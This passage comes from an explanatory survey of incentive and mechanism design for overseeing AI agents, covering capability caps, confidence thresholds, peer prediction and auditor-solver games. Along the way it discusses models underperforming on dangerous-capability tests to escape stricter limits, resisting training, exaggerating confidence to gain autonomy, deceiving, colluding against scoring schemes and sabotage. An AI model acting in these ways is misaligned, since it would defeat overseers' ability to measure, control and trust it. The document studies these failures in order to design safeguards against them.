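Σₖ [G(tₖ, tₖ) − G(tₖ, tₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0

G(t, t′) is the payoff type t can expect if it claims to be t′ and then acts as suits it best under the rewards meant for t′. The formula therefore covers double deviations, in which an agent lies about its type and then disobeys its instructions. It must hold for every cycle in which each type can imitate the next. For a finite problem, a computer can quickly check whether rewards can induce a particular policy, but finding the best policy is harder.

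In this framework, it is harder to get an agent to reveal its preferences than its abilities. If strong agents can imitate weak ones but never the reverse, there are no cycles to check and the honesty condition holds automatically. The principal can add a bonus for demonstrating ability, which weak agents cannot collect. Agents that differ only in their preferences can all imitate one another, so there are cycles to check and the condition can fail.

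### Underperforming on evaluations

When the principal can offer permissions but not bonuses, hidden ability becomes a problem again. Bergemann and colleagues study this case with a simple model in which the right action, such as the amount of money a task requires, is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent sees the right number but prefers to exceed it by a fixed amount, its *bias*. The principal's loss is the squared difference between the action and the right number. The principal can set a cap, such as a spending limit, but cannot check what the right number was.

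If the bias is 0.25 and the agent can take any action, it always overshoots the right number by 0.25, and the expected loss is 0.25² = 0.0625. With a cap of 0.75, the agent still overshoots by 0.25 when the right number is below 0.5, but chooses 0.75 when the right number is above 0.5. The expected loss falls to about 0.042. This cap is the best because 0.75 is the average of the numbers from 0.5 to 1, the range where the cap binds. In general, the best cap is 1 minus the bias, so it is tighter for more biased agents.

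Suppose agents also differ in ability, meaning the highest action they can take, and the principal sets each agent's cap based on a test of that ability. Every biased agent wants a loose cap. If a lower score earns a looser cap, strong agents will underperform to get it. A cap based on the test therefore works only if it stays the same or rises with the score.

The following example has two equally likely agents. The weaker agent can take actions up to 0.9 and the stronger up to 1. One has no bias and the other has a bias of 0.5.

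| | Bias falls with ability | Bias rises with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent: bias and best cap | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.9 |
| Stronger agent: bias and best cap | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Expected loss if the principal could see each agent's type | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Expected loss if the test score determines the cap | 0.042 | 0.071 |
| Expected loss with the best single cap (0.65) | 0.054 | 0.054 |

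If bias falls with ability, testing the agent works as well as knowing its type directly. The stronger agent gets the looser cap by showing what it can do. The weaker, biased agent would like the same cap but cannot pass the test.

If bias rises with ability, the principal would like to restrict the stronger agent more tightly. But that agent would then fail the test on purpose to get the cap of 0.9 meant for the weaker one, so the principal does best by giving both agents the same cap and ignoring the score. Bergemann and colleagues prove these results for a continuous range of abilities. In a mixed case, where agents of medium ability are the most biased, the best schedule gives a range of agents the same cap and loosens it only for those that prove themselves very capable.

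With a single cap, the agent gets the same treatment whatever it scores. Doing its best on the test is then one of many optimal choices, and the revelation principle guarantees only that it is optimal. The principal should therefore not treat a low score as evidence of low ability. A tiny bonus for high scores would make doing its best the agent's only optimal choice.

Bergemann and colleagues regard the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as mechanisms of this kind. The policies link deployment to tested capability and require stronger safeguards for more capable models. A model that values freedom of action may expect a higher score to bring stricter limits, and so have a reason to underperform. Ordinary benchmarks may not expose the deception, because experimenters have shown that models can do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general scores.

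A bonus could change the result for agents whose bias rises with ability. In the example, the stronger agent gains about 0.26 in its own payoff by underperforming. If the principal offered a bonus slightly larger than that for a high score, the agent would take the test honestly, and the expected loss would fall from 0.054 to 0.042. During training, developers can reinforce high scores, although the same paper cites work in which models resisted by not trying out the relevant behaviour, which left nothing to reinforce. After training, a bonus would work only if the model responded to a promised reward, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives reason to doubt that it would. A cap avoids this problem because it limits the agent whether or not the agent cares about rewards.

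The principal also needs to know whether bias rises or falls with ability, which a test of ability cannot reveal. Suppose it believes that bias falls with ability when in fact it rises. It then sets a cap of 1 for high scores and 0.5 for low ones. The strong, biased agent willingly passes the test, and the expected loss is 0.104. The principal could have limited its loss to 0.083 without an agent, by always choosing 0.5.

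Finally, the agent's preferences must be the same after the test as during it. Bergemann and colleagues note that a model's measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and they suggest reading their results as specific to a given prompt. A test under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to an agent that later works under another.

### Average bias and uncertainty about bias

Training methods differ in how biased the agents they produce are on average and in how sure the principal can be about any one agent's bias. Bergemann and colleagues call these properties *mean alignment* and *interpretability*. Interpretability is high when the principal's beliefs about the bias have a low variance. To compare the two properties, Bergemann and colleagues assume that every agent can take any action and sees the right number, so that agents differ only in bias.

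No menu of permissions beats a single cap here. More biased agents want looser caps, while the principal wants to give them tighter ones, so any menu that agents choose from honestly gives the most freedom to the wrong ones. If the average bias is m and the variance is v, the best cap is

1 − √(m² + v)

as long as no agent's bias exceeds the cap. The principal therefore responds to a higher average bias and to greater uncertainty in the same way, by tightening the cap.

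With the best cap, improving alignment makes it more valuable to improve interpretability, and vice versa. A better aligned agent gets more freedom, so it matters more whether the principal can predict how the agent will use it. Without a cap, the expected loss is m² + v, so the benefit of reducing one term does not depend on the other.

The effect of uncertainty can be surprising, as these examples show. Where there are two possible biases, they are equally likely.

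| Possible biases | Best cap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for certain | 0.90 | 0.0087 |
| 0 or 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.0154 |
| 0.4 for certain | 0.60 | 0.0747 |
| 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.0726 |

Uncertainty nearly doubles the loss when the average bias is 0.1, but slightly reduces it when the average bias is 0.4. The loss falls in the second case because the cap restrains an agent with a bias of 0.5, while an agent with a bias of 0.3 makes better use of its freedom.

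In this model, learning a particular agent's bias never harms the principal, so these results give it no reason to prefer knowing less. The last two rows compare a training method that always produces a bias of 0.4 with one that produces a bias of either 0.3 or 0.5. If the principal could look inside an agent from the last row and see its bias, it could set a cap of 0.7 when the bias was 0.3 and 0.5 when the bias was 0.5, and the expected loss would fall to 0.0687. Interpretability researchers usually want this kind of knowledge about a particular agent.

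A principal that can set a cap may also prefer a different training method. In one numerical example, methods that produce a lower average bias leave more uncertainty about the agent's bias. Without a cap, the principal would choose a method with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. With the best cap, it would choose a method with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap limits the damage that the most biased agents can do.

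### Contracts for agents with unknown options

In all these examples, the principal knows which types are possible and how likely each one is. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) drops this assumption. The principal knows some of the actions a worker can take, but not what other actions may be available or how likely they are. It pays the worker according to output and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

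Suppose the worker gets a third of the output, and one known action takes 200 worth of effort and produces 1,800 on average. The worker nets 600 − 200 = 400 from this action, so any unknown action it prefers must pay it at least 400. The principal gets twice as much as the worker is paid, so the principal gets at least 800. In the worst case, the worker discovers an effortless action that produces only 1,200.

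Carroll proves that no contract gives the principal a better guarantee than the best linear one, which pays the worker a fixed share of output. The principal knows only that the worker will earn at least a certain amount, and keeping its own earnings in a fixed ratio to the worker's is the best way to turn this into a guarantee for itself. If the best action the principal knows of costs c and produces y on average, the optimal share is √(c/y), which is one-third in the example, and the guarantee is (√y − √c)².

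A principal cannot improve its guarantee by asking the worker about its abilities through a menu of contracts, one for each set of abilities, although it could if it observed those abilities directly. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that a principal can strictly improve on the best single linear contract by randomising among several, provided that the best single contract pays a share above zero and that the principal regards randomising as protection against the unknown.

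Carroll's result would suit AI systems well, since developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. But it assumes that unknown actions cannot be very harmful to the principal or very attractive to the agent for reasons other than pay. Carroll warns that the model is unsuitable if, for example, the worker could steal all the output. If unknown actions could bring the worker a private benefit of up to 500, the best guarantee in the example would fall from 800 to about 255, and with benefits of 1,600 it would disappear. If the worker could instead sabotage the principal, so that the worst possible outcome was a loss of 10,000 rather than no output, the best contract would guarantee only that the principal lost no more than about 1,070, since it would have to pay the worker a great deal not to do damage. The principal would be safer hiring nobody. UK AISI lists finding the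 best mechanism for an agent capable of sabotage as an open problem, in which the principal must weigh a lower probability of harm against a less useful agent.

Unlike wages, rewards for an AI system may cost the principal almost nothing. In the example, a principal with free rewards could raise the worker's share without limit, and the guaranteed output would approach the full 1,800. A large enough reward could also outweigh any private benefit of limited size. But rewards work only if the agent values them and the measure of output includes the damage. If an agent can sabotage something the measure leaves out, a larger share of the measured output gives it no reason to stop.

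### When confidence earns autonomy

An agent's confidence in its own work is also private information. A developer might ask a coding agent how likely its change is to be correct, and let it proceed on its own only if the reported probability is above some threshold. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) show in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* how this arrangement can undermine honest reporting.

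Developers can reward accurate confidence with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the reported probability and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure). If the score is all that matters, an agent does best to report its true probability of success. But if it also gains from acting alone, it will exaggerate whenever

k > (threshold − p)²

where p is its true probability of success and k is the value it places on approval relative to the accuracy penalty. If k is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.7, an agent whose true probability is between 0.5 and 0.7 reports 0.7 and gets approval.

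The trilemma is that, if the most useful action sometimes has a probability of success below the threshold, an agent cannot always choose that action, always report its true confidence and always act without asking permission. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an agent that honestly reports confidence below the threshold does not get approval. Under a strict threshold, the agent can achieve any two of the three: it can report honestly and ask for permission, exaggerate and proceed, or choose a less useful action that is more likely to succeed, if there is one.

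The principal can still approve the right actions by allowing for exaggeration. To approve exactly those with a probability of at least 0.7, it should set the threshold at 0.7 + √k = 0.9. An agent with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 then reports 0.9, while an agent below 0.7 would have to exaggerate too much for approval to be worthwhile. This fails if k exceeds 0.09, because even requiring a report of 1 would not deter every agent below 0.7. This method also requires that the principal know k, that k be the same for every task, and that the agent not switch to a different action to gain approval.

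By the logic of the revelation principle, the principal could exaggerate on the agent's behalf, approving any report of at least 0.7 and scoring reports between 0.7 and 0.9 as if they were 0.9. Honesty would then be optimal for the agent, but no better than any other report in that range, so the principal would learn little from the exact number. Lovén and colleagues rule out such changes by assuming that the principal's scoring rule strictly rewards accuracy.

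Small exaggerations can be difficult to detect, because the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size. Halving the exaggeration quadruples the number. An agent can also pass a standard audit without revealing to the principal which tasks are risky. These audits check whether actions reported as 80% likely to succeed do so about 80% of the time, so an agent that succeeds in 80% of all its tasks can pass by reporting 80% for every one.

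To test the theory, Lovén and colleagues had the language model Qwen-2.5-7B generate up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions, and derived a confidence level for each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. A program then selected the answer with the best combination of Brier penalty and a bonus for confidence above the threshold. With no bonus, choosing among 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. Adding the largest bonus raised the penalty by 41%. On questions the model usually got wrong, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence level between the threshold of 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Two other models gave similar results. However, the researchers wrote the bonus into the selection program, so the model itself had no incentive to exaggerate. The experiment shows that selection for approval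 can favour overconfident answers, but not that a model would learn to exaggerate during training.

Lovén and colleagues suggest two remedies, both of which give up some autonomy. The first binds the agent to report honestly and to pass tasks below the threshold to a competent human or a stronger system, which requires a way to enforce the commitment. The second has a separate critic report the confidence level and rewards the critic only for accuracy. The critic gains nothing from approval, so it has no reason to exaggerate, but it must know as much as the agent about the chance of success. Small errors in its reports barely affect its accuracy score, but the share of tasks it wrongly approves grows in proportion to those errors.

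## Scoring agents against one another

Rewarding an agent for accurate confidence works only if the principal eventually learns whether the agent was right. The principal often doesn't, because nobody can check the answer or checking takes more effort than the work itself. In *peer prediction*, the principal instead compares reports from several agents that have looked at the same thing. With suitable rewards, honesty can be each agent's best choice even though the principal never learns the truth.

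### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule scores a forecaster on the probabilities she states and what then happens. The rule is *strictly proper* if she can maximise her expected score only by stating her true beliefs.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. A rule that scores her by the probability she gave to the actual result is not proper, because her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she reports 70%, but 0.7 if she reports 100%. The logarithmic rule, which scores her by the natural logarithm of that probability, is strictly proper. Her expected score is then −0.61 if she reports 70%, −0.76 if she reports 90% and minus infinity if she reports 100%. The negative scores are not a problem, since adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the best report.

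The Brier score is strictly proper too, as long as the agent does not also gain autonomy through its report, as it does in Lovén and colleagues' trilemma.

### From auctions to peer prediction

Peer prediction scores an agent's report against another agent's report instead of an observed outcome such as the weather. The idea comes from auction theory. In 1988 the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean studied auctions in which the bidders' private values are correlated. A company that values an oil field highly has probably seen promising data, so it expects its rivals to value the field highly too. The seller can pair each report a bidder might make with a bet on what the rivals will report, and design the bets so that, on average, an honest bidder breaks even and a liar loses money. If bidders with different values have sufficiently different beliefs about their rivals, the seller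 can learn every value and keep the whole gain from the sale.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) applies this idea to product reviews. In its example, half of all products are good, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks the next buyer will have a good one with probability 0.54. If the principal paid buyers for agreeing with each other, that buyer would therefore claim to have had a good experience.

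Instead, the principal treats her report as a forecast. It works out what a buyer with the reported experience would expect the next buyer to say, and scores that forecast with the logarithmic rule. A report of "good" becomes a forecast that the next report will be good with probability 0.71, and a report of "bad" becomes a forecast of 0.54. If the next buyer is honest, the expected scores are as follows:

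| | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Had a good experience** | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| **Had a bad experience** | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honesty is best in both rows. Better information raises a reviewer's expected score, so the principal can also multiply the scores until the gain outweighs the effort of examining the product carefully.

In this scheme the principal must know how common good products are and how reliable experience is. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, had already found a way to do without that knowledge. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. The answer then earns

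ln (share of respondents who gave it / share that respondents predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of the predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If 30% of respondents answer yes and the average prediction was 20%, a yes earns 0.41 and a no earns −0.13.

People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. They therefore expect the average prediction to be too low, and their own answer to be the one most likely to prove more common than predicted. This holds even for those who think they are in the minority. The guarantee requires a large number of respondents.

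### Controlling actions through reports

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scores to control what agents do. In their example, the state of the world is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents are of type H. If it is 0, one agent, chosen at random, is H and the other is L. Each agent knows only its own type. The principal wants both agents to take the action that matches the state, 1 or 0, but the agents always prefer action 1.

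An H agent believes that the other is H with probability 2/3, and an L agent is certain of it. The principal scores each report with the quadratic rule, which doubles the probability that the reported type gives to the other agent's report and subtracts the sum of that type's squared probabilities:

| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Reports L** | 1 | −1 |

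If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from honesty and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from lying. An L agent expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. The principal then prescribes action 1 if both report H and action 0 otherwise, and prohibits all other actions. It also subtracts from the reward whatever the agent gains from the prescribed action, so the agent is indifferent to which action is prescribed.

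Bergemann and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can implement any behaviour the agents are able to carry out, provided that different types hold different beliefs about the other agents. A lie lowers the expected score by

Λ × (squared distance between the two types' beliefs)

where Λ is the size of the stakes. In the example the squared distance is 2/9. When types differ in their preferences, a liar may gain something because the principal subtracts the wrong amount, but this gain is limited, and a large enough Λ outweighs it.

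Bergemann and colleagues call the result a benchmark, and it would be hard to apply in practice. The principal has to know what every type believes about the others, and its rewards must be free and unlimited. Suppose H agents thought the other agent was H with probability 0.51 and L agents thought so with probability 0.50. The squared distance between these beliefs would be 0.0002, so the principal would need a Λ of 5,000 to outweigh a gain of 1 from lying. If the principal was wrong about the beliefs by even one percentage point, the same Λ could make lying more rewarding than telling the truth.

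Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. In the example, one agent can always report H while the other always reports L. Neither gains by switching (1/9 > −1 and 1 > 7/9), and both then always take action 0, which is wrong half the time.

### Coupled rewards

Bergemann and colleagues also describe a scheme in which the agents report nothing and each one's reward depends on the other's action. Suppose two agents each choose a number. The principal wants both to choose the right number, which only the agents can see. Agent 1 prefers a number 0.2 above the right one, and agent 2 prefers a number 0.4 below it. The principal does not know these biases, but it knows that agent 2's bias is always −2 times agent 1's.

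1. The principal announces a penalty that depends on D, the difference between the two numbers. Agent 1 will lose 2.83 × D² and agent 2 will lose 6.17 × D². Agent 2's penalty is heavier because its bias is larger.
2. Each agent works out the other's bias from its own, and weighs its preferred number against the penalty for disagreeing.
3. In the only equilibrium, agent 1 exceeds the right number by 0.03 and agent 2 falls short by 0.03.
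4. The difference between their numbers, 0.06, is one-tenth of the difference between their biases, 0.6. Together with the known link, it reveals that the biases are 0.2 and −0.4.

The principal doesn't have to calculate the biases, because when the agents' numbers differ by 0.06, the penalties almost exactly offset each agent's bias. In general, the numbers differ by η(b₂ − b₁), where b₁ and b₂ are the biases and the principal chooses η (0.1 here). A smaller η means heavier penalties and brings both agents closer to the right number.

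The scheme depends on the link between the biases. Heavy but equal penalties would also make the agents agree, but on a number about 0.1 too low. If both agents had a bias of 0.2 in the same direction, they would agree exactly and incur no penalty, though both would be wrong by 0.2. The principal would conclude that neither was biased. Bergemann and colleagues note that the scheme cannot achieve the ideal result when the biases can take any combination of values. They leave open how best to couple rewards in that case.

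### Peer prediction with language models

Bergemann and colleagues' principal knows what each type believes. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get the necessary probabilities from a language model, which can assign a probability to any text. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, then estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. The model that supplied the other answer earns

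log P(first answer, given the other answer) − log P(first answer)

and the process repeats for every pair. An honest, informative answer should make the others easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs, and that no equilibrium pays any of them more.

To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers and then tried to restore its accuracy. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers.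 It also worked better than having SmolLM, or a model with 7 billion parameters, judge the answers directly.

The method worked best with weak experts. Direct judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. According to Qiu and colleagues, weak experts work better because they rely on another model's answer to make their prediction, while a strong expert can solve the problem alone, so that answer hardly changes its prediction.

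The method is also limited because its scores correlated only weakly with the correctness of individual answers. The correlation was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24, so a principal that has a capable judge it trusts may do better to use that judge. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

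Most of the deceptive models in these tests had been prompted to deceive, although the results were similar for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. The training pairs were also fixed in advance, so the models could not learn to coordinate against the score.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses Prelec's truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from a single model and treated each as a separate respondent. In SmolLM3-3B, the share of true/false answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%. Of four other models, only one improved significantly on the same questions, and the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of that model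 to test.

Prelec's theory may not explain the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much, even though that reward does not directly favor one answer over another. A variant of the truth serum with a stronger guarantee of honesty did not significantly reduce sycophancy.

### Agreeing on an uninformative answer

If every other buyer in the product example reports a good experience regardless of what happened, a buyer who does the same scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, and one who reports a bad experience scores ln 0.54 = −0.62. Always reporting a good experience is therefore an equilibrium, and it scores higher than honest reporting, which averages −0.63.

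One fix is to choose the scoring rule more carefully. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong et al., 2016) shows that when there are two possible signals, a modified scheme can give agents a higher payoff in the honest equilibrium than in any other.

Another approach is to compare answers across several tasks, as in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016). In the simplest version, agents earn a point if they agree about the same product and lose a point if their reports on two different products match. Honest buyers agree about the same product 62.5% of the time and match on different products 54.5% of the time, so they earn 0.08 points on average. Buyers who always say "good" match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves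 that uninformative reporting is still an equilibrium under such a scheme, but it earns nothing.

A score of zero may not be enough to change a learning agent's behavior. In Mytsyk and colleagues' method, 64 identical responses with fully confident predictions all score zero, so training does not change the model. The model can even be rewarded as it converges on one answer, because an answer that is taking over is more common than the predictions suggest. Two of their training runs ended with the model giving the same answer to everything.

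### Shared errors

Peer prediction rewards an agent for reporting what it believes, so it cannot correct a mistake that all the agents make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

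p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims will both accept 1% of them if their errors are independent, but 3.5% if the correlation is 0.28. Among the 15 models tested, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

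Using models from different developers may be only a weak remedy. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for selecting answers by consensus among independently trained models, and identifies uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition. But when Gorbett and colleagues mixed model families, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, even though the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

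Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require the principal to know the correct answers. The principal asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish their error from agreement on the truth. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

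### Wrong assumptions about beliefs

The product example also assumes that the buyer and the principal agree about how common good products are. Suppose the principal thinks half are good but the buyer thinks 80% are. After a bad experience, the buyer still expects the next report to be good with probability 0.66. She expects a score of −0.67 from an honest report and −0.65 from a lie, so she lies.

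Radanovic and Faltings (2017), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, note that this is unavoidable if the principal asks a single question, does not know the agents' beliefs and asks only for the answer. They show that such a principal can still use a scheme in which the expected number of dishonest reports grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. Other designs collect more information, either by asking for predictions, as Prelec does, or by comparing answers across many tasks.

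Qiu and colleagues offer a different fix, proving that honesty is approximately an equilibrium even when beliefs differ, as long as there are many models and many experts and their beliefs all come from the same population. A lie that would fool one expert is then unlikely to succeed across the whole group. More models and experts are needed as beliefs become more varied, and a principal with a handful of similar models may not meet the condition.

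### Coordinated lying

All these guarantees concern an agent that lies while the others are honest, but agents can also lie together. If every agent says "bad" for "good" and "good" for "bad", their reports predict one another as well as honest ones would. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that no mechanism in a large class can reward honesty strictly more than every such relabelling. The best mechanism it offers rewards honesty as much as any relabelling and more than any other equilibrium in which all agents behave alike.

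Mytsyk and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to arrive at a relabelling by accident, because a model usually starts out close to honest and a mixture of honest and inverted answers earns less than either alone. Agents could still coordinate deliberately, but a principal that knows the answers to a few questions can detect a complete inversion by mixing those questions in with the others, provided that the agents cannot tell which questions these are.

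A smaller group can also gain. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives an example with 100 agents in which 40 do better on average by agreeing, before seeing their signals, to all report the same one. The agreement fails if every member must still expect to gain after seeing its own signal, because those who see the opposite signal would do better to report it honestly. Copies of one model resemble the agents that agree beforehand, since training has fixed how they will all respond.

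Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models in which one, two or three were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when only one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. With this smaller expert, a deceptive model would generally have raised its own score by switching to honesty, however many of the others were deceptive. That incentive only helps against models that each pursue their own score, and Qiu and colleagues have no guarantee for models that pursue a joint one.

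## Training one agent to check or argue with another

Peer prediction scores agents that all do the same job. A principal can also divide the work, so that one agent answers questions and another earns its reward by finding mistakes in the answers. The checking agent has its own incentives, and it may stop checking when the expected reward no longer justifies the effort.

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled criminals as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance of getting caught and the punishment. Later economists added that police and inspectors respond to incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models.

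### The inspection game

In their model, a *solver* gives either a proper answer or a persuasive wrong one, and an *auditor* decides whether to pay for a check. Five quantities matter:

- the temptation, Ω, which is what the solver gains from a wrong answer (ordinary training can create one by rewarding answers that merely look right)
- the penalty gap, g, which is how much less the solver earns if an audit exposes a wrong answer
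- the catch reward, c, which the auditor earns for exposing a wrong answer
- the audit cost, k, which the auditor pays for every check
- the false-positive cost, f, which the auditor also pays if the answer turns out to be right

Suppose the solver is aligned, meaning that it answers properly, with probability p, and the auditor checks with probability q. A wrong answer gains the solver Ω and costs it qg on average, so the solver prefers a proper answer if qg is greater than Ω. An audit is worthwhile for the auditor if

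(1 − p)c − pf − k > 0

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the solver always answers properly, audits only cost the auditor money, so it stops. Wrong answers then pay, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and regular audits drive the solver back to proper answers. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, which means that both players choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent:

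p = (c − k) / (c + f) and q = Ω / g

With a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.1, a false-positive cost of 0.5, a temptation of 0.2 and a penalty gap of 1, the solver is aligned 0.9/1.5 = 60% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of the time. The table shows what happens when the principal changes one of these values.

| | Solver aligned | Auditor checks | Wrong and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
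| Original values | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Penalty gap of 2 | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Catch reward of 2 | 76% | 20% | 19% |
| No false-positive cost | 90% | 20% | 8% |

Doubling the penalty gap halves auditing and leaves alignment at 60%, so more wrong answers go undetected. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. In equilibrium, the solver's behaviour must keep the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so it depends only on the auditor's payoffs. The principal must therefore change those payoffs to get better answers. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, people inspected less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the equilibrium predicts.

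The paradox arises because the auditor can choose to check less. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a protocol, which they did not test, in which a judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the judge makes no mistakes, the solver's expected loss from a wrong answer is at least that share times the penalty gap, whatever the auditor does. With a temptation of 0.2 and a penalty gap of 4, reviewing slightly more than 5% of unflagged answers would deter the solver. A larger penalty does help here, because the principal has committed to a rate of review. The principal can also penalise the auditor for errors that a random review exposes, so the auditor can't gain simply by not flagging answers.

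### Rewards that keep changing

The principal would ideally have a solver that always answers properly and an auditor that rarely needs to check. This is not an equilibrium if the solver has any temptation to do otherwise. Learning agents may not settle at the mixed equilibrium either, since each keeps adjusting to the other. But they adjust gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues propose continually changing the rewards to hold the agents near the behaviour the principal wants.

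Their training has an inner level, where the agents learn, and an outer level, where a controller learns which rewards to give them:

1. The controller picks one of eight reward tables. Some pay the solver more for declining to answer, for example, and others pay the auditor more for catching errors.
2. The solver trains for 75 steps under this table while the auditor stays fixed.
3. The auditor trains for 75 steps under the same table while the solver stays fixed.
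4. Both agents work on problems set aside for evaluation, and the controller scores the results by the principal's own values. A correct answer that the auditor accepts is worth 1, a caught error 0.5, declining to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught error −1.
5. The controller updates its estimate of how good the table is, and returns to the first step.

To choose a table, the controller draws a random score for each one, centred on its recent average result, and picks the highest. Scores vary more for tables the controller has used less, so it keeps trying those tables. It gives older results less weight because a table's effect changes as the agents learn. The main run repeated this loop for 80 rounds. In a side experiment with the same total amount of training, fewer and longer rounds worked better, perhaps because the agents need time to respond before the controller can judge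 a table.

### Results on programming problems

Agarwal and colleagues used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined. The auditor read the program and either wrote a single test that it predicted the program would fail, or declined. The training set contained 3,609 problems from three public collections. The researchers called a program that failed the official tests a hallucination, and measured hallucinations as a share of all responses, including those in which the solver declined.

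On 200 held-out problems, the hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6% with changing rewards. There were three main baselines, and none of them improved much:

- Training the solver alone, with the same total number of training steps, led to a rate of 62.2%.
- Training both agents with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 led to 60.8%.
- Training both agents with the default table, one of the controller's eight, led to 59.8%.

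Training with changing rewards reduced hallucinations by 52% compared with the best baseline. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of recent contest problems, the hallucination rate was 56.8%, 32% lower than the 84.0% for the model trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

The default table failed as one might expect from the inspection game. As the solver improved, the auditor had less reason to look for errors. In a check partway through training, it declined to write a test 99.7% of the time.

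Most of the reduction in hallucinations seems to come from declining to answer rather than from better programming. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer everything, it failed on 58% of the held-out problems and 85% of the LiveCodeBench problems, close to the original model's hallucination rates of 62% and 85%. But the solver mostly declined problems it would have failed. Its forced answers to those problems were wrong 86% of the time in the held-out set and 99% of the time on LiveCodeBench. It still declined too often on LiveCodeBench, where it solved fewer problems than the model trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 and scored lower than the original model by the principal's values.

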